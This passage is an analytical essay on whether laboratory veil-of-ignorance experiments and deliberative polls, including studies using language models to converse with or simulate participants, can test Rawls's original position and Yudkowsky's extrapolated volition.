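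The sessions with losses and wider income differences were a short step in this direction and showed no trend towards the difference principle. But air pressure is a single quantity, whereas an experiment can approach the original position in several ways, which may push people's choices in different directions. Higher stakes might make people more protective of the worst-off, while better knowledge of economics might make them less protective if it convinced them that high taxes discourage work. Improving only one of these conditions could therefore move people's choices further from the ideal one.

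Frohlich and Oppenheimer raise a more serious problem when they argue, against Rawls and Harsanyi, that nobody can work out what people would choose in the original position, because its description includes too little about what those people know and want. They quote the philosopher Stephen Darwall's warning that if we distance ourselves too far from our preferences, we have no basis for choice. If this is right, there may be no fact about what people would choose under ideal conditions. In that case, experiments would have no definite answer to approximate, whereas measurements of motion can approach the result that a law of motion predicts for a perfect vacuum. Students in the laboratory make definite choices only because they bring their own beliefs and politics, which vary, as the high income floors chosen in Warsaw suggest.

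A defender of the method could trust only the conclusions that hold however experimenters settle the details it leaves open. Support for some kind of guaranteed minimum comes close to meeting that standard, but support for any particular minimum does not.

### The Rawlsian reply

A follower of Rawls can object that the experiments never tested his argument, because the parties in the original position are hypothetical and no one can observe their behaviour. Rawls stipulates what they know and what motivates them. As Paulo and Pölzler explain, he makes them mutually disinterested, so each wants to advance their own plan of life and none envies the others. The students in the experiments could also care about other people. One wanted to be rich, but without feeling that others were going hungry. That was a decent motive, but no party in the original position could act on it, because Rawls's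 parties protect the hungry only in case they turn out to be hungry themselves.

The parties also choose something much larger than the students did. In Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, they agree on principles for the basic structure of society, and these principles then regulate all later agreements. The basic structure is the system formed by a society's main institutions, and Rawls later described it as something people enter only by birth and leave only by death. A student who disliked the group's rule could leave after an hour or two.

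The Rawlsian's most important reply is still that Rawls used the original position to display reasons we already accept, not to forecast votes. He calls it a "device of representation". The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing Rawls in the London Review of Books, wrote that anyone willing to reason in this way is prepared to consider what is fair, and that a remarkable number of critics had missed this point. Similarly, a judge who asks what a reasonable driver would have done is applying a standard of care and doesn't need to survey drivers.

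Pölzler and Paulo (2021) point out in *Thought experiments and experimental ethics* that even if most people would refuse to push the man off the footbridge in a trolley case, pushing him might still be morally required.

The reply is a good defence against the claim that 81 groups of students refuted Rawls. But if real choices could never count against his argument, they could never support it either, and Rawls would have to rely entirely on his own reasoning, which did not persuade Harsanyi.

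### When would the data still matter?

Paulo and Pölzler doubt that the original position only displays reasons Rawls already had. His method of justification, reflective equilibrium, involves adjusting the description of the choice situation, the theory of rational choice and the candidate principles until they fit together and support each other. A mere illustration could not provide such support, so the veil must help justify the principles. If people behind a close approximation of the veil regularly chose other principles, that would be a sign that the parts don't fit. Even if the veil is only an illustration, the same finding would show that it is a bad one, because it leads people to the wrong principles.

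Experiments are even more relevant to the simpler veils that other philosophers use. Peter Singer and three colleagues used one to defend quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by its quality, against criticism from John Harris. They imagine two self-interested people who both need a treatment when there is only enough for one. Each knows both patients' conditions but not which patient they will be.

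Suppose only one of two patients can be treated, and treatment would give the first ten good years and the second two. A policy of treating the first offers each person an even chance of ten years, or five years on average. Treating the second offers one year on average, and tossing a coin offers three. Singer and his colleagues conclude that self-interested people would choose the system that saves whoever has most to gain. An experimenter can reproduce nearly everything in this case, since it doesn't involve a whole society or require hiding people's own psychology from them. Paulo and Pölzler think that Harris's argument would suffer if most participants chose as Singer predicts. But a participant who preferred the coin toss might be thinking about fairness instead of their own prospects, so the experimenter would still have to find out why people made their choices.

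Data can also show whether a veil of ignorance removes the bias it is meant to remove. Paulo and Pölzler suggest comparing how strongly people's choices depend on their own characteristics with and without the veil. For example, rich participants might choose a low-tax rule 40 percentage points more often than poor ones when everyone knows their own position, but only five points more often behind the veil. If nothing else explained the change, the veil would have removed most of the bias. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's data don't allow this comparison, because all the groups that chose a rule did so before learning their incomes.

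Even if a veil makes people more impartial, other methods might work better. Paulo and Pölzler describe an experiment by Fernando Aguiar, Alice Becker and Luis Miller that compared a veil with the impartial spectator method, in which people judge a distribution as outsiders. The spectator method was better at producing impartial choices.

The results should not depend on irrelevant details either, such as whether people set aside their age or their gender first. In 2020, Paulo and Pölzler knew of no research on this. Researchers have since found that judgments about self-driving cars made behind the veil seem to vary with the order of information, which is some reason to worry.

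Paulo and Pölzler argue that philosophers are also susceptible to the order and wording of questions, so we can't assume that their training would prevent such mistakes or that only their judgments should count. Researchers could exclude participants who fail a comprehension test, or run the same experiments on philosophers. If the philosophers chose a different principle from everyone else, we would still need a reason to prefer their answer.

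### Which veil do people find compelling?

Frohlich and Oppenheimer invite critics to ask whether they described the conditions of impartiality correctly. In *The varieties of impartiality, or, would an egalitarian endorse the veil?*, Bruner and Lindauer (2020) put a version of that question to experimental participants by asking how attractive they found various descriptions of the original position. Earlier experiments had shown that the circumstances of choice strongly affect which arrangements people accept, so a theorist has to justify choosing one set of circumstances over another.

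The answers suggest that no single choice situation can give social contract theorists a starting point that everybody accepts and from which they can derive principles. If some people find Rawls's veil compelling and others prefer Harsanyi's equal chances, an experiment that faithfully reproduces one will not persuade those who favour the other.

Bruner and Lindauer also found no robust relationship between how people ranked the choice situations and how they ranked principles of distribution. Some prominent contract theorists had expected one. An egalitarian, for example, might favour the description of the original position most likely to lead to equality. The lack of a clear link is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that people don't simply pick whichever procedure will give them the result they want. But it also means many people may endorse a procedure and then dislike the principle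 it produces. Rawls would tell them to revise one or the other until the two fit, and people could reasonably differ over which to revise.

### Could a guaranteed minimum be reasonable?

Rawls later allowed for more disagreement about principles of distribution. In the expanded edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls (2005) asks how citizens with different religious and moral beliefs can justify laws to one another. He answers that they should appeal to political conceptions of justice that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. He holds that many conceptions meet this standard, and that "justice as fairness", the theory that includes the difference principle, "is but one" of them.

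All of these conceptions share three features:

- They list certain basic rights, liberties and opportunities.
- They give these special priority, especially over the general good.
- They ensure that all citizens have "adequate all-purpose means" to make effective use of their freedoms.

The third feature does not mention the difference principle, so a conception that replaced that principle with a guaranteed minimum could be reasonable if it protected the basic liberties and set the minimum high enough. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose a rule of this general form, but they voted only on income. The lowest floor any group set, $2,000 a year, would hardly have provided adequate means.

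Rawls's reason for this pluralism, which does not rest on experiments, is that people can interpret the underlying ideas, such as society as a fair system of cooperation, in various ways and so arrive at different principles. He still thought justice as fairness had "a certain special place" among the reasonable conceptions.

Estlund (1996), in *The Survival of Egalitarian Justice in John Rawls's Political Liberalism*, argues that readers confuse justice with legitimacy if they conclude that Rawls came to regard a guaranteed minimum as just as good as the difference principle. A law is legitimate if the state may properly use its power to enforce it, and a legitimate law can be less just than the alternatives. On Estlund's reading, a legitimate constitution must protect the basic liberties, but Rawls leaves the difference principle to legislation. People can more easily agree on what the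 basic liberties are, and tell whether a state respects them, than settle how income should be distributed. Estlund finds the same division between constitution and legislation in *A Theory of Justice*, so he sees no retreat from the difference principle.

If a parliament votes for a generous income floor instead of the difference principle, Rawls could accept the law as legitimate and still think a more just one was available. The popularity of the floor constraint in experiments doesn't settle which law is more just. It doesn't even show that people could reasonably reject the difference principle, because, as Estlund points out, controversy alone doesn't prove that any of the objections is good.

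### Does a poll's result count as consent?

Fishkin's analogy with medicine also concerns legitimacy. A patient's agreement to an operation means little if the patient does not know what it involves, and Fishkin thinks the collective consent of "we the people" should likewise be informed. Since most voters never study most issues, he sees a choice between opinion that is actual but "debilitated" and opinion that is deliberative but counterfactual, meaning that most people do not hold it. A deliberative poll is supposed to reveal the second kind.

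Keren's *Science and Informed, Counterfactual, Democratic Consent* examines this analogy together with a similar proposal by the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argues that scientists' research priorities should match what citizens would choose after ideal deliberation. Since the public as a whole never becomes informed, Keren compares it to a patient who cannot decide for themselves. Doctors and relatives should try to decide as the patient would have if competent. If they are sure that an unconscious Jehovah's Witness would have refused a blood transfusion, they should not give one, even if it would be best for the patient.

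The patient's hypothetical choice therefore has authority even when it is bad. If the analogy holds, a government should follow the informed public's hypothetical choice even when it has good reason to think that choice mistaken. Keren notes that Fishkin doesn't always commit to so strong a view. Keren accepts the milder view that the poll is good evidence about what to do.

Keren makes two objections to the stronger view. First, the Jehovah's Witness gives up their own interests for their own values, whereas a government that follows an informed majority may give up some people's interests for other people's values. Second, villagers about to lose their homes to a motorway have no reason to see the decision as an expression of their own autonomy.

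The other objection is that a public may not have coherent views for the government to follow. Keren shows this with the discursive dilemma, in which each person's views are consistent but the majority's views are not. The table applies Keren's example to a pesticide.

| Citizen | The pesticide kills bees | If it kills bees, the government should ban it | The government should ban it |
|---|---|---|---|
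| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each citizen's answers are consistent, but the majority answers are not. Most citizens believe that the pesticide kills bees, and most believe that the government should ban it if it does, yet most oppose a ban. The government must either ban a pesticide that most citizens want to allow or ignore what follows from the majority views on the other two questions.

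Better information would sometimes solve the problem. If the evidence convinced C that the pesticide kills bees, C would have to support the ban, and the majority's views would become consistent. But the same pattern could remain if the citizens were fully informed and disagreed only about values. A majority in a poll would then oppose the ban, but this wouldn't show that the ban conflicts with what most people value.

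### Why a hypothetical vote is not a vote

Actual elections also let majorities overrule minorities and can produce inconsistent results, so these objections may seem to count against elections too. Keren replies that an actual decision has an authority that a hypothetical one lacks, and cites Dworkin's objection to Rawls that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose a woman would have lent her neighbour her car yesterday if he had asked. He didn't ask, so he has no right to take it today. If she had promised it to him, she would have a new reason to hand over the keys. A hypothetical agreement can at most reveal reasons that existed anyway, for example that he needs a car and she doesn't.

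Keren's explanation is that an unconscious patient's hypothetical choice should count because relatives infer it from values the patient really held. But researchers infer the public's informed choice from an experiment, so Keren thinks we can't assume that it expresses the public's actual values.

This seems too pessimistic as a general claim, because participants bring their values with them. Suppose a man cares most about his electricity bill and opposes wind power because he thinks it would double the bill. He learns that it would add $3 a month and drops his objection. His new opinion follows from what he already cared about, much as the patient's refusal of blood does. If the weekend instead led him to care less about money, Keren's doubt would apply. Organizers could often tell these cases apart by asking participants about their priorities and their factual beliefs separately, before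 and after the event.

Keren's point about authority still applies even where the values are the same. The man's neighbours never voted for wind power, and it would be odd to say they had consented to it.

Keren still thinks deliberative polls are valuable as evidence, particularly where scientists and the public disagree. Suppose 80% of scientists but only 30% of the public support a new farming technology. The public might know too little, or it might have different interests. A deliberative poll helps separate these explanations because its participants share the public's interests but know more about the subject. If the participants' support rises to 75%, members of the public have reason to suspect they were missing something. If it stays near 30%, the scientists should consider whether people distrust them or stand to lose from the technology.

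Keren also warns against treating a poll as a substitute for an informed public. If policy only had to match what informed citizens would choose, it would hardly matter how badly schools and the media misinformed actual citizens.

### Must everyone else defer?

A deliberative poll is a kind of mini-public, which is a small group of citizens, usually chosen at random, who deliberate on behalf of everyone. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that giving mini-publics a role in political decisions would make the political system as a whole less legitimate. She quotes Fishkin's own remark that a sample speaking for the nation differs from the whole citizenry speaking for itself.

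The objection becomes stronger as deliberation becomes more effective. If participants change their minds, their final opinions no longer match those of the people at home. Everyone else then has to accept a conclusion they may disagree with, from a discussion they did not take part in. Lafont calls this blind deference. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, she defends using mini-publics to help citizens participate rather than to make decisions.

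Fishkin answers with the example of a 2011 deliberative poll on Japanese pensions. The government was considering a system in which each worker would save in a private fund. Support for it among participants fell from 69% to 29% after they considered the risk of investing for their own retirement. Fishkin argues that someone who supported private funds but did not take part would not have to follow this result blindly, because the reason for the change was clear and they could judge it for themselves.

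Support fell by 40 percentage points, so at least 40 of every 69 initial supporters, or 58%, changed their minds. A supporter who resembles those in the sample should therefore think they would probably have changed theirs too. That gives them a good reason to look at the arguments again, but no duty to agree, and they may have thought about pensions more carefully than most.

Fishkin also points out that the government has to decide something. If it consults public opinion, it can poll people who have barely considered the issue or people who have thought it through. He compares this to choosing between jurors' verdicts from before and after the trial, where nobody would prefer the first. The comparison supports the informed poll over the ordinary one. But a jury's verdict binds a defendant because the law gives juries that power, and a deliberative poll has no such power unless someone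 grants it.

Fishkin's more ambitious answer is to let everybody take part. He and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman have proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which voters would be paid to discuss the issues in local gatherings of about 500, divided into small groups. If nearly everyone attended, few people would have to defer to a discussion they had missed. Fishkin hopes that online meetings and automated moderators could make this affordable. But if many people stayed home, those who came would probably be unrepresentative, and the event would lose the main advantage of a random sample. Fishkin recognizes this difficulty, and says that existing institutions rarely achieve political equality, deliberation and mass participation together.

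For now, Fishkin sees deliberative polls as a second-best solution that can inform elected governments. A deliberative poll in Mongolia recommended changes to the constitution, some of which were later adopted. In his view, polls have a degree of decision-making power when elected authorities adopt their recommendations. Lafont's objection has less force in these cases because the poll is only advisory and the elected authorities remain responsible. Citizens can't remove a random sample, but they can vote against the authorities who adopted its recommendations.

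## Can extrapolated volition be tested this way?

Extrapolated volition requires far more than a weekend of study, so a deliberative poll can test at most its earliest stage. The results are still useful because if opinions diverge or depend on accidents at that stage, we have less reason to expect a single answer from a much longer process.

### What each clause asks for

Yudkowsky defines humanity's extrapolated volition in a series of short clauses and explains each one. The table matches them with the nearest real procedure.

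| Clause | Nearest procedure | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Knew more | Deliberative poll | Most of the relevant facts |
| Thought faster | Deliberative poll | Any increase in ability |
| Were more the people we wished we were | None, though a veil limits partiality | A way to remove motives that people disown |
| Had grown up farther together | Deliberative poll | Years of shared life |
| Wishes converge and cohere | None needed, since researchers can measure this | |
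| Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish | None | Participants' control over the procedure |

Deliberative polls come closest to meeting the knowledge condition of extrapolated volition. But nobody knows exactly what a carbon tax would do in twenty years, so organizers can't tell participants the answer the way someone could tell Fred which box holds the diamond. They can only let participants hear experts who disagree.

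"Thought faster" partly means having more time to think. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would find a much simpler way after another week's thought. A weekend of discussion provides some of that extra thought. The phrase also covers thinking more cleverly, as if with more neurons, which no poll provides.

The clause about being better people is the hardest to imitate. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells himself that Steve is dangerous, when his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's volition. A veil of ignorance might also stop Fred, since he could turn out to be Steve. But he would still hate Steve and would only be kept from acting on it during the experiment, while the clause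 is about what he would want without the hatred. A veil also imposes impartiality on people who don't want to be impartial. None of the experiments described so far asked participants which of their motives they would rather not have, and then tried to weaken those motives.

Yudkowsky does use a thin veil of ignorance to help decide whose wishes to extrapolate. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it fair that he should own the world, and asks what anyone else would advise a programmer to do about people like Dennis. The programmer deletes the adviser's own name from the advice before reading it, so advisers can't recommend themselves. The extrapolated people would know who they are, so the experiments on income rules bear more on how people might agree to such a project than on what they would want at the end of it.

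The phrase "grown up farther together" rules out extrapolating what each person would decide alone, because people become kinder partly through the influence of others. A deliberative poll supplies a few days of such influence. Yudkowsky would also exclude social influences that people would not want counted, much as moderators restrain participants who dominate a discussion. But the organizers of a poll choose which influences to limit, whereas in his proposal that choice should depend on what people themselves would wish.

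Yudkowsky also grades extrapolations by distance. People would readily agree with a short-distance result if someone explained it. They would need long education and argument before they agreed with a medium-distance result, and they would find a long-distance result incomprehensible. A weekend of deliberation can test short-distance extrapolations and perhaps some medium-distance ones.

### Four predictions

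If extrapolation leads somewhere definite, four things should be true of the part that researchers can observe:

- Groups that deliberate separately reach similar conclusions.
- The order and framing of the information don't change the conclusion.
- Each further round of deliberation changes opinions less than the one before.
- Someone who knows people's earlier views and the information they will receive can forecast where they will end up.

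Failed predictions would not refute the definition of extrapolated volition, because Yudkowsky expects some volitions to be unpredictable ("spread") or self-contradictory ("muddle"). Where there is too much of either, he wants the AI to stop and call a programmer rather than guess. So extrapolation gives no usable answer on an issue where the predictions fail, and if they fail on most issues, the AI has little to act on.

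### Do separate groups reach similar conclusions?

The Texas electricity polls offer a rough test because several companies put similar questions to separate samples. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) reports how participants in six of these polls ranked four ways of meeting demand: renewable energy, conservation, new fossil-fuel plants and buying electricity from elsewhere. The table shows four of the six polls, and its percentages are shares of the participants with a recorded first choice.

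| Company | Renewables first, before and after | Conservation first, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SWEPCO | 69% → 29% | 17% → 51% |
| CPL | 68% → 16% | 11% → 47% |
| Entergy | 62% → 38% | 18% → 51% |
| HL&P | 63% → 59% | 17% → 21% |

The four samples started out much alike. Afterwards, three preferred conservation, while the fourth still preferred renewables. The 21-point gap between Entergy and HL&P on renewables is about four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But the customers lived in different parts of Texas, and people with different needs may reasonably reach different conclusions. Many participants also had no recorded first choice before the event. At SWEPCO, only 149 of 232 had one before and 224 did afterwards, so some of the change may come from people who had not previously ranked the options.

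These rankings also complicate the best-known Texas result, the large rise in the share of people willing to pay more for renewable energy. In three of the four polls, far fewer people ranked renewables first after deliberating. The same person can become willing to pay $3 a month for wind power and also decide that insulating houses should come first. A prediction that informed Texans "would want renewables" would therefore be right or wrong depending on whether the poll asked what people would pay for or what they would put first.

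Groups within a single poll can also move differently. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2021 online poll with 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities. A language model scored each statement in the discussions as opposing a proposal (0), neutral (1) or supporting it (2). When a group's average score was half a point higher, its members' opinions moved about 0.8 points further towards the proposal on a 0–10 scale. The link was somewhat weaker, but still clear, among people who had not spoken about that proposal.

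The platform assigned people to groups at random, and the groups worked through the same agenda, so the differences suggest that conclusions depend partly on who happens to say what. They don't prove it, because participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then said so in the discussion. Their statements would then reflect the change rather than cause it.

In a large poll, most of these differences between groups would average out. Two polls of sixty groups each could agree closely even if their individual groups did not, which is enough for estimating public opinion. Such agreement is less reassuring about extrapolated volition, because humanity would grow up together only once, so the variation between single groups is a better guide to how much the outcome depends on chance.

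A cleaner test would use two random samples of the same population and two briefings written by separate teams. Nobody seems to have run such a test, although it is practical. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes an online climate poll with 962 participants in 104 groups, and organizers could split a poll of that size in two.

### Structure without consensus

The definition also requires people's wishes to converge and cohere. Deliberation seems to bring some order to people's disagreements, but it often doesn't bring people closer to agreement.

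List and colleagues studied rankings of three or more options on 13 issues in nine deliberative polls. As an earlier section explained, majority voting cannot go round in circles if everyone's ranking fits a single line, such as from cheapest to greenest. In a real group some rankings won't fit, so the researchers used the measure

S = m/n,

where n is the number of people and m is the largest number whose rankings fit the same line. Suppose 100 people rank coal, gas and wind. If 80 rankings fit the line coal, gas, wind, and no other line fits more, S is 0.8. The other 20 people put gas last, which doesn't fit because gas lies in the middle.

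S rose by 0.10 on average. The largest rise, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on whether towns around New Haven should share tax revenue. S also rose more among participants who finished with more knowledge of the subject (0.15, against 0.05 for the rest), which suggests that not all of them were just copying the rankings of politicians they liked.

List and colleagues measured agreement itself by squaring the share of people who favoured each option and adding the squares. The sum is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same favourite. It rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. In the SWEPCO poll, it fell from 0.52 to 0.37 while S rose from 0.41 to 0.56, so participants became more divided over the best option even though more of them ranked the options along the same dimension.

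This is useful for democracy, because the option that the middle voter prefers can then beat every other option in a majority vote. But it falls well short of what Yudkowsky means by coherence, which is strong agreement that no strong disagreement counters. A compromise can win every vote even if hardly anyone ranks it first, and winning that way doesn't make it a shared wish. Yudkowsky also considers how strong and clear preferences are, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

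Deliberation sometimes drives people further apart. Goyal and colleagues examined a 2022 forum about online spaces, organized with Meta, that covered 71 questions and 32 countries. Opinions became more spread out on 28 questions and less spread out on 43. In the control group, they became more spread out on only two. A similar forum in 2023 mostly produced convergence, with opinions becoming more spread out on just four of 44 questions. So convergence may depend on the issue, and anyone who claims that human values converge in general has to explain the exceptions.

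### Does the order or framing matter?

Deliberation probably reduces one kind of path dependence. When majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the winner depends on the order of the votes, so whoever sets the agenda can influence the result. Such cycles become less likely when more people judge the options along the same dimension, such as left to right, and like an option less the further it is from their favorite in either direction. Deliberation seems to increase the share of people whose preferences fit this pattern.

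There is much less evidence about whether the order of information affects people's conclusions. In the New Haven experiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, total support for revenue sharing rose by 0.40 among people who discussed it first and by 0.31 among those who discussed it second, a gap that may be due to chance. But this experiment varied the order of two separate topics. A stricter test would vary the order of the arguments on one topic, and no deliberative poll appears to have done so. Nor has anyone compared polls that framed the same facts differently. The veil experiments suggest that both could matter, since the order of information and the labels on the options sometimes changed people's choices.

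Suppose half the participants heard the case for a nuclear plant on Saturday and the case against it on Sunday, while the others heard them in the reverse order. If the two groups ended up with different views, the organizers could bring everyone back and go through all the arguments again. A difference that lasted through several rounds would be a serious problem for extrapolated volition, because it would mean that people with the same values and information could settle permanently on different views, whereas one that disappeared would matter little, since it would show only that a weekend was too short.

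Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable ways of starting an extrapolation might all lead to the same end, or might settle at different ends that each look best by their own standards. He would be content with any of them as long as it was a good place to live. But accepting any of them means giving up the idea that there is one thing humanity would want, and it requires some other standard for what counts as a good place.

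### Do the changes get smaller?

A before-and-after survey can establish little about where opinion would eventually settle. In Texas, the share of participants willing to pay for renewables rose from 52% to 84%. A second weekend might have moved support to 85%, 95% or 60%. The data are compatible with all three, but only 85% would suggest that people had nearly finished changing their minds.

Suppose each new weekend changed support by a constant fraction r of the previous change. Support would then approach

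52 + 32/(1 − r)

per cent. If r were 0.1, it would settle near 88%, and if r were 0.3, near 98%. A negative r would make it swing back and forth. Two surveys can't tell us r. A third survey could, but only a fourth would start to test the assumption that r stays constant.

In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among people who took a side, the share in favour of resuming was 57.0% before participants received any information, 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session.

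This looks like the predicted pattern, but it is weak evidence for it. The stages were different kinds of treatment rather than repetitions of one treatment. Opinion had moved only two points to begin with, which left little room for later changes to be smaller. The figures also exclude undecided people, so many of them could have made up their minds without changing the ratio.

List and colleagues also expected diminishing returns, but in the structure of opinion rather than its direction. They could not test this directly, so they compared issues. S rose by 0.14 on issues that had received little public attention, such as electricity policy, but did not rise on three well-known ones, including the future of the British monarchy. Perhaps the public had already done most of its deliberating about the monarchy. But the issues also differed in other ways, such as the number of options.

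The ten-month follow-up to America in One Room didn't test the effects of further deliberation, because its participants had gone back to ordinary life in the meantime. To test those effects, researchers would need to bring the same people back several times, with new evidence and new experts each time. No such series of studies seems to exist.

### Can anyone forecast the result?

An AI that acted on people's extrapolated volition would have to predict it, since it could not first put billions of people through years of study. Deliberative polls can test such predictions on a small scale. A forecaster could use participants' first answers and the briefing to predict their final answers.

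Forecasts of averages are more promising than forecasts of individuals, which can only be so accurate. Goyal and colleagues took pairs of participants and checked whether the one who was more favourable at the start was still more favourable at the end. On the median question in the 2022 forum, about 38% of pairs swapped order, but so did about 35% of pairs among controls, who only answered the survey twice. Many people evidently had no settled answer, and a forecast can hardly be more reliable than the answers it is meant to predict.

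#### Talking to a model

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared the effects of deliberative polls with those of talking to a language model. In the study, 4,088 people in the United States each gave their views on proposals from one of 12 topics. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls and covered taxes, benefits, energy, voting and AI chatbots. Three-quarters of the participants were then assigned to discuss their topic with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest to talk to a model about travel. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average.

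Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The association was statistically significant for the chatbot questions (p = 0.01) and for the other political questions (p = 0.02). People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so answering the questions twice or using a chatbot does not alone explain the association.

Hewitt and colleagues show the correlations in charts and give only their significance in the text. As a rough guide, if about 30 proposals were independent observations, p = 0.02 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.4. The polls' results would then account for less than a fifth of the variation in the conversations' effects. Proposals on the same topic are not independent, so the actual correlation could be quite different. Random error in both sets of results also tends to lower the observed correlation.

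A correlation doesn't show that the two processes produce the same final opinions. If every conversation moved opinion a tenth as far as the matching poll, the correlation would be perfect, but the final opinions would differ. The spread of opinion also shrank in the polls but grew slightly after the conversations, although the growth was not significantly greater than in the control group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but did not narrow after the conversations.

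The models talked to real people, and the researchers measured how those people reacted. The result suggests that a cheap conversation with a model could give an early hint of which way a poll will go. Because the models did not forecast anything, it does not show that a model can work out what people would conclude without asking them.

#### Simulating the participants

Two studies from September 2026 tested that more directly, and the models did badly. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) used data from America in One Room. They told five models to answer as particular participants, described by 13 characteristics such as party, age and income, before and after reading balanced briefings. The table shows the average change, on a scale from 0 to 10, in answers to five questions about the opposing party. Positive numbers mean more hostility.

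| Respondents | Average change |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

One model moved in the wrong direction, three moved five to seven times too far, and one hardly moved. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with encyclopedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess, the simulated participants of both GPT-5.1 and Gemini still became less hostile, by 0.75 points. A shift in the correct direction is therefore little evidence that a model can forecast what people learn from a briefing.

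GPT-5.1 did better on policy, which is closer to what extrapolated volition is about. Its answers moved in the opposite direction to real people's on 12 of 47 policy questions, while guessing would do so on about half. The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because they were given only the briefing, while the real participants also spent days in discussion and questioned experts.

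Jang and colleagues included discussion and used newer models, including two versions of GPT-6, with their reasoning mode switched off. They built 498 simulated participants from first-wave survey records of the Shin-Kori poll, put them in groups of six and had them debate for three rounds. With all six models, a majority of participants ended up against resuming construction. Support ranged from 31% to 49%, compared with 59% in the real panel.

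A forecast of no change in opinion would have missed the real result by about two points, while the best of the six simulated debates missed it by ten points. Any future forecasting method should have to beat the no-change forecast, particularly on issues where opinion moves a lot.

When the researchers asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, so a lack of that information doesn't explain their failure. Discussion also had little effect. When each simulated participant was shown only its own earlier statements, the final results differed by at most nine points. The records contained only age, sex, province, occupation, party and an initial answer, which the standard simulation left out. Fuller records or stronger models might well do better. But for now these simulations can't replace a real deliberative poll, let alone a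 longer extrapolation that nobody could check.

### Objections that data cannot settle

Philosophers have long debated a similar idea about individuals. Full-information theories hold that what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if they knew everything relevant. Several objections to these theories would remain even if all four predictions came true.

David Velleman argued that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they are presented. A famine can appear as a table of deaths, a photograph or a story about one family. Researchers can test whether people choose differently after seeing each one. If they do, the data won't show which presentation an idealized chooser should see, and requiring that the chooser know "all the facts" doesn't settle it either.

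David Sobel argued that comparing two lives properly requires knowing what each is like from the inside, but some experiences exclude others. Someone who has lived in a large city cannot know how village life feels to a person who has never known anything else. If they tried the lives one after another, the first would change how the second felt. Forgetting each life before starting the next would avoid this, but they would still have to weigh the memories together at the end, and it isn't clear that anyone could.

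Connie Rosati asked why the informed person's wishes should have authority over the actual person. So much knowledge might change someone's personality, turning them into a stranger whose advice the actual person had no reason to take. Defenders can reply that the informed person should only advise, by saying what they would want if they were back in the actual person's position. This helps when the two differ in practical ways, as when an expert skier recommends the gentle slope to a beginner, but it helps less if the adviser has come to care about different things.

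The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses three related problems in *On the limits of idealized values*: circularity, indeterminacy and passivity. Someone has to choose the procedure that turns a person into their ideal self. If the ideal self should choose it, we first need to know which procedure produces that self. If several procedures seem equally good but lead to different values, the theory gives no way to choose between them. A person who always waits to learn what an ideal self would want is avoiding decisions they have to make themselves.

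Yudkowsky's clause about extrapolating "as we wish" is directly circular. He answers that programmers have to start somewhere, and that they could then use a reasonable first procedure to work out a better one. This is sensible, but it makes the starting point important unless different starting points lead to the same result. Carlsmith concludes that idealized values are a poor candidate for a privileged and authoritative standard, especially without strong empirical assumptions. Convergence is presumably one of those assumptions, so experiments could make it more or less plausible that idealized values are such a standard. But they could not show that people ought to defer to the opinions they converge on, since a whole population could converge on a mistake.

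The best defense of the experiments is that a proxy can refute particular forecasts even if it can't confirm the ideal. Suppose a politician had said in 2017 that South Koreans would reject the new reactors if they heard the arguments properly. The Shin-Kori panel heard the arguments for weeks, and about 59% of those who took a side wanted to resume construction. The politician could reply that people need to learn more, but would then have to name the missing facts, which organizers could include in the next briefing.

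The politician can always appeal to a more distant ideal that no panel will ever reach, so no panel can refute the claim about what people would ultimately want, but the claim is then a bad reason for overruling them. Yudkowsky himself thinks that people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's real wishes should not be believed.
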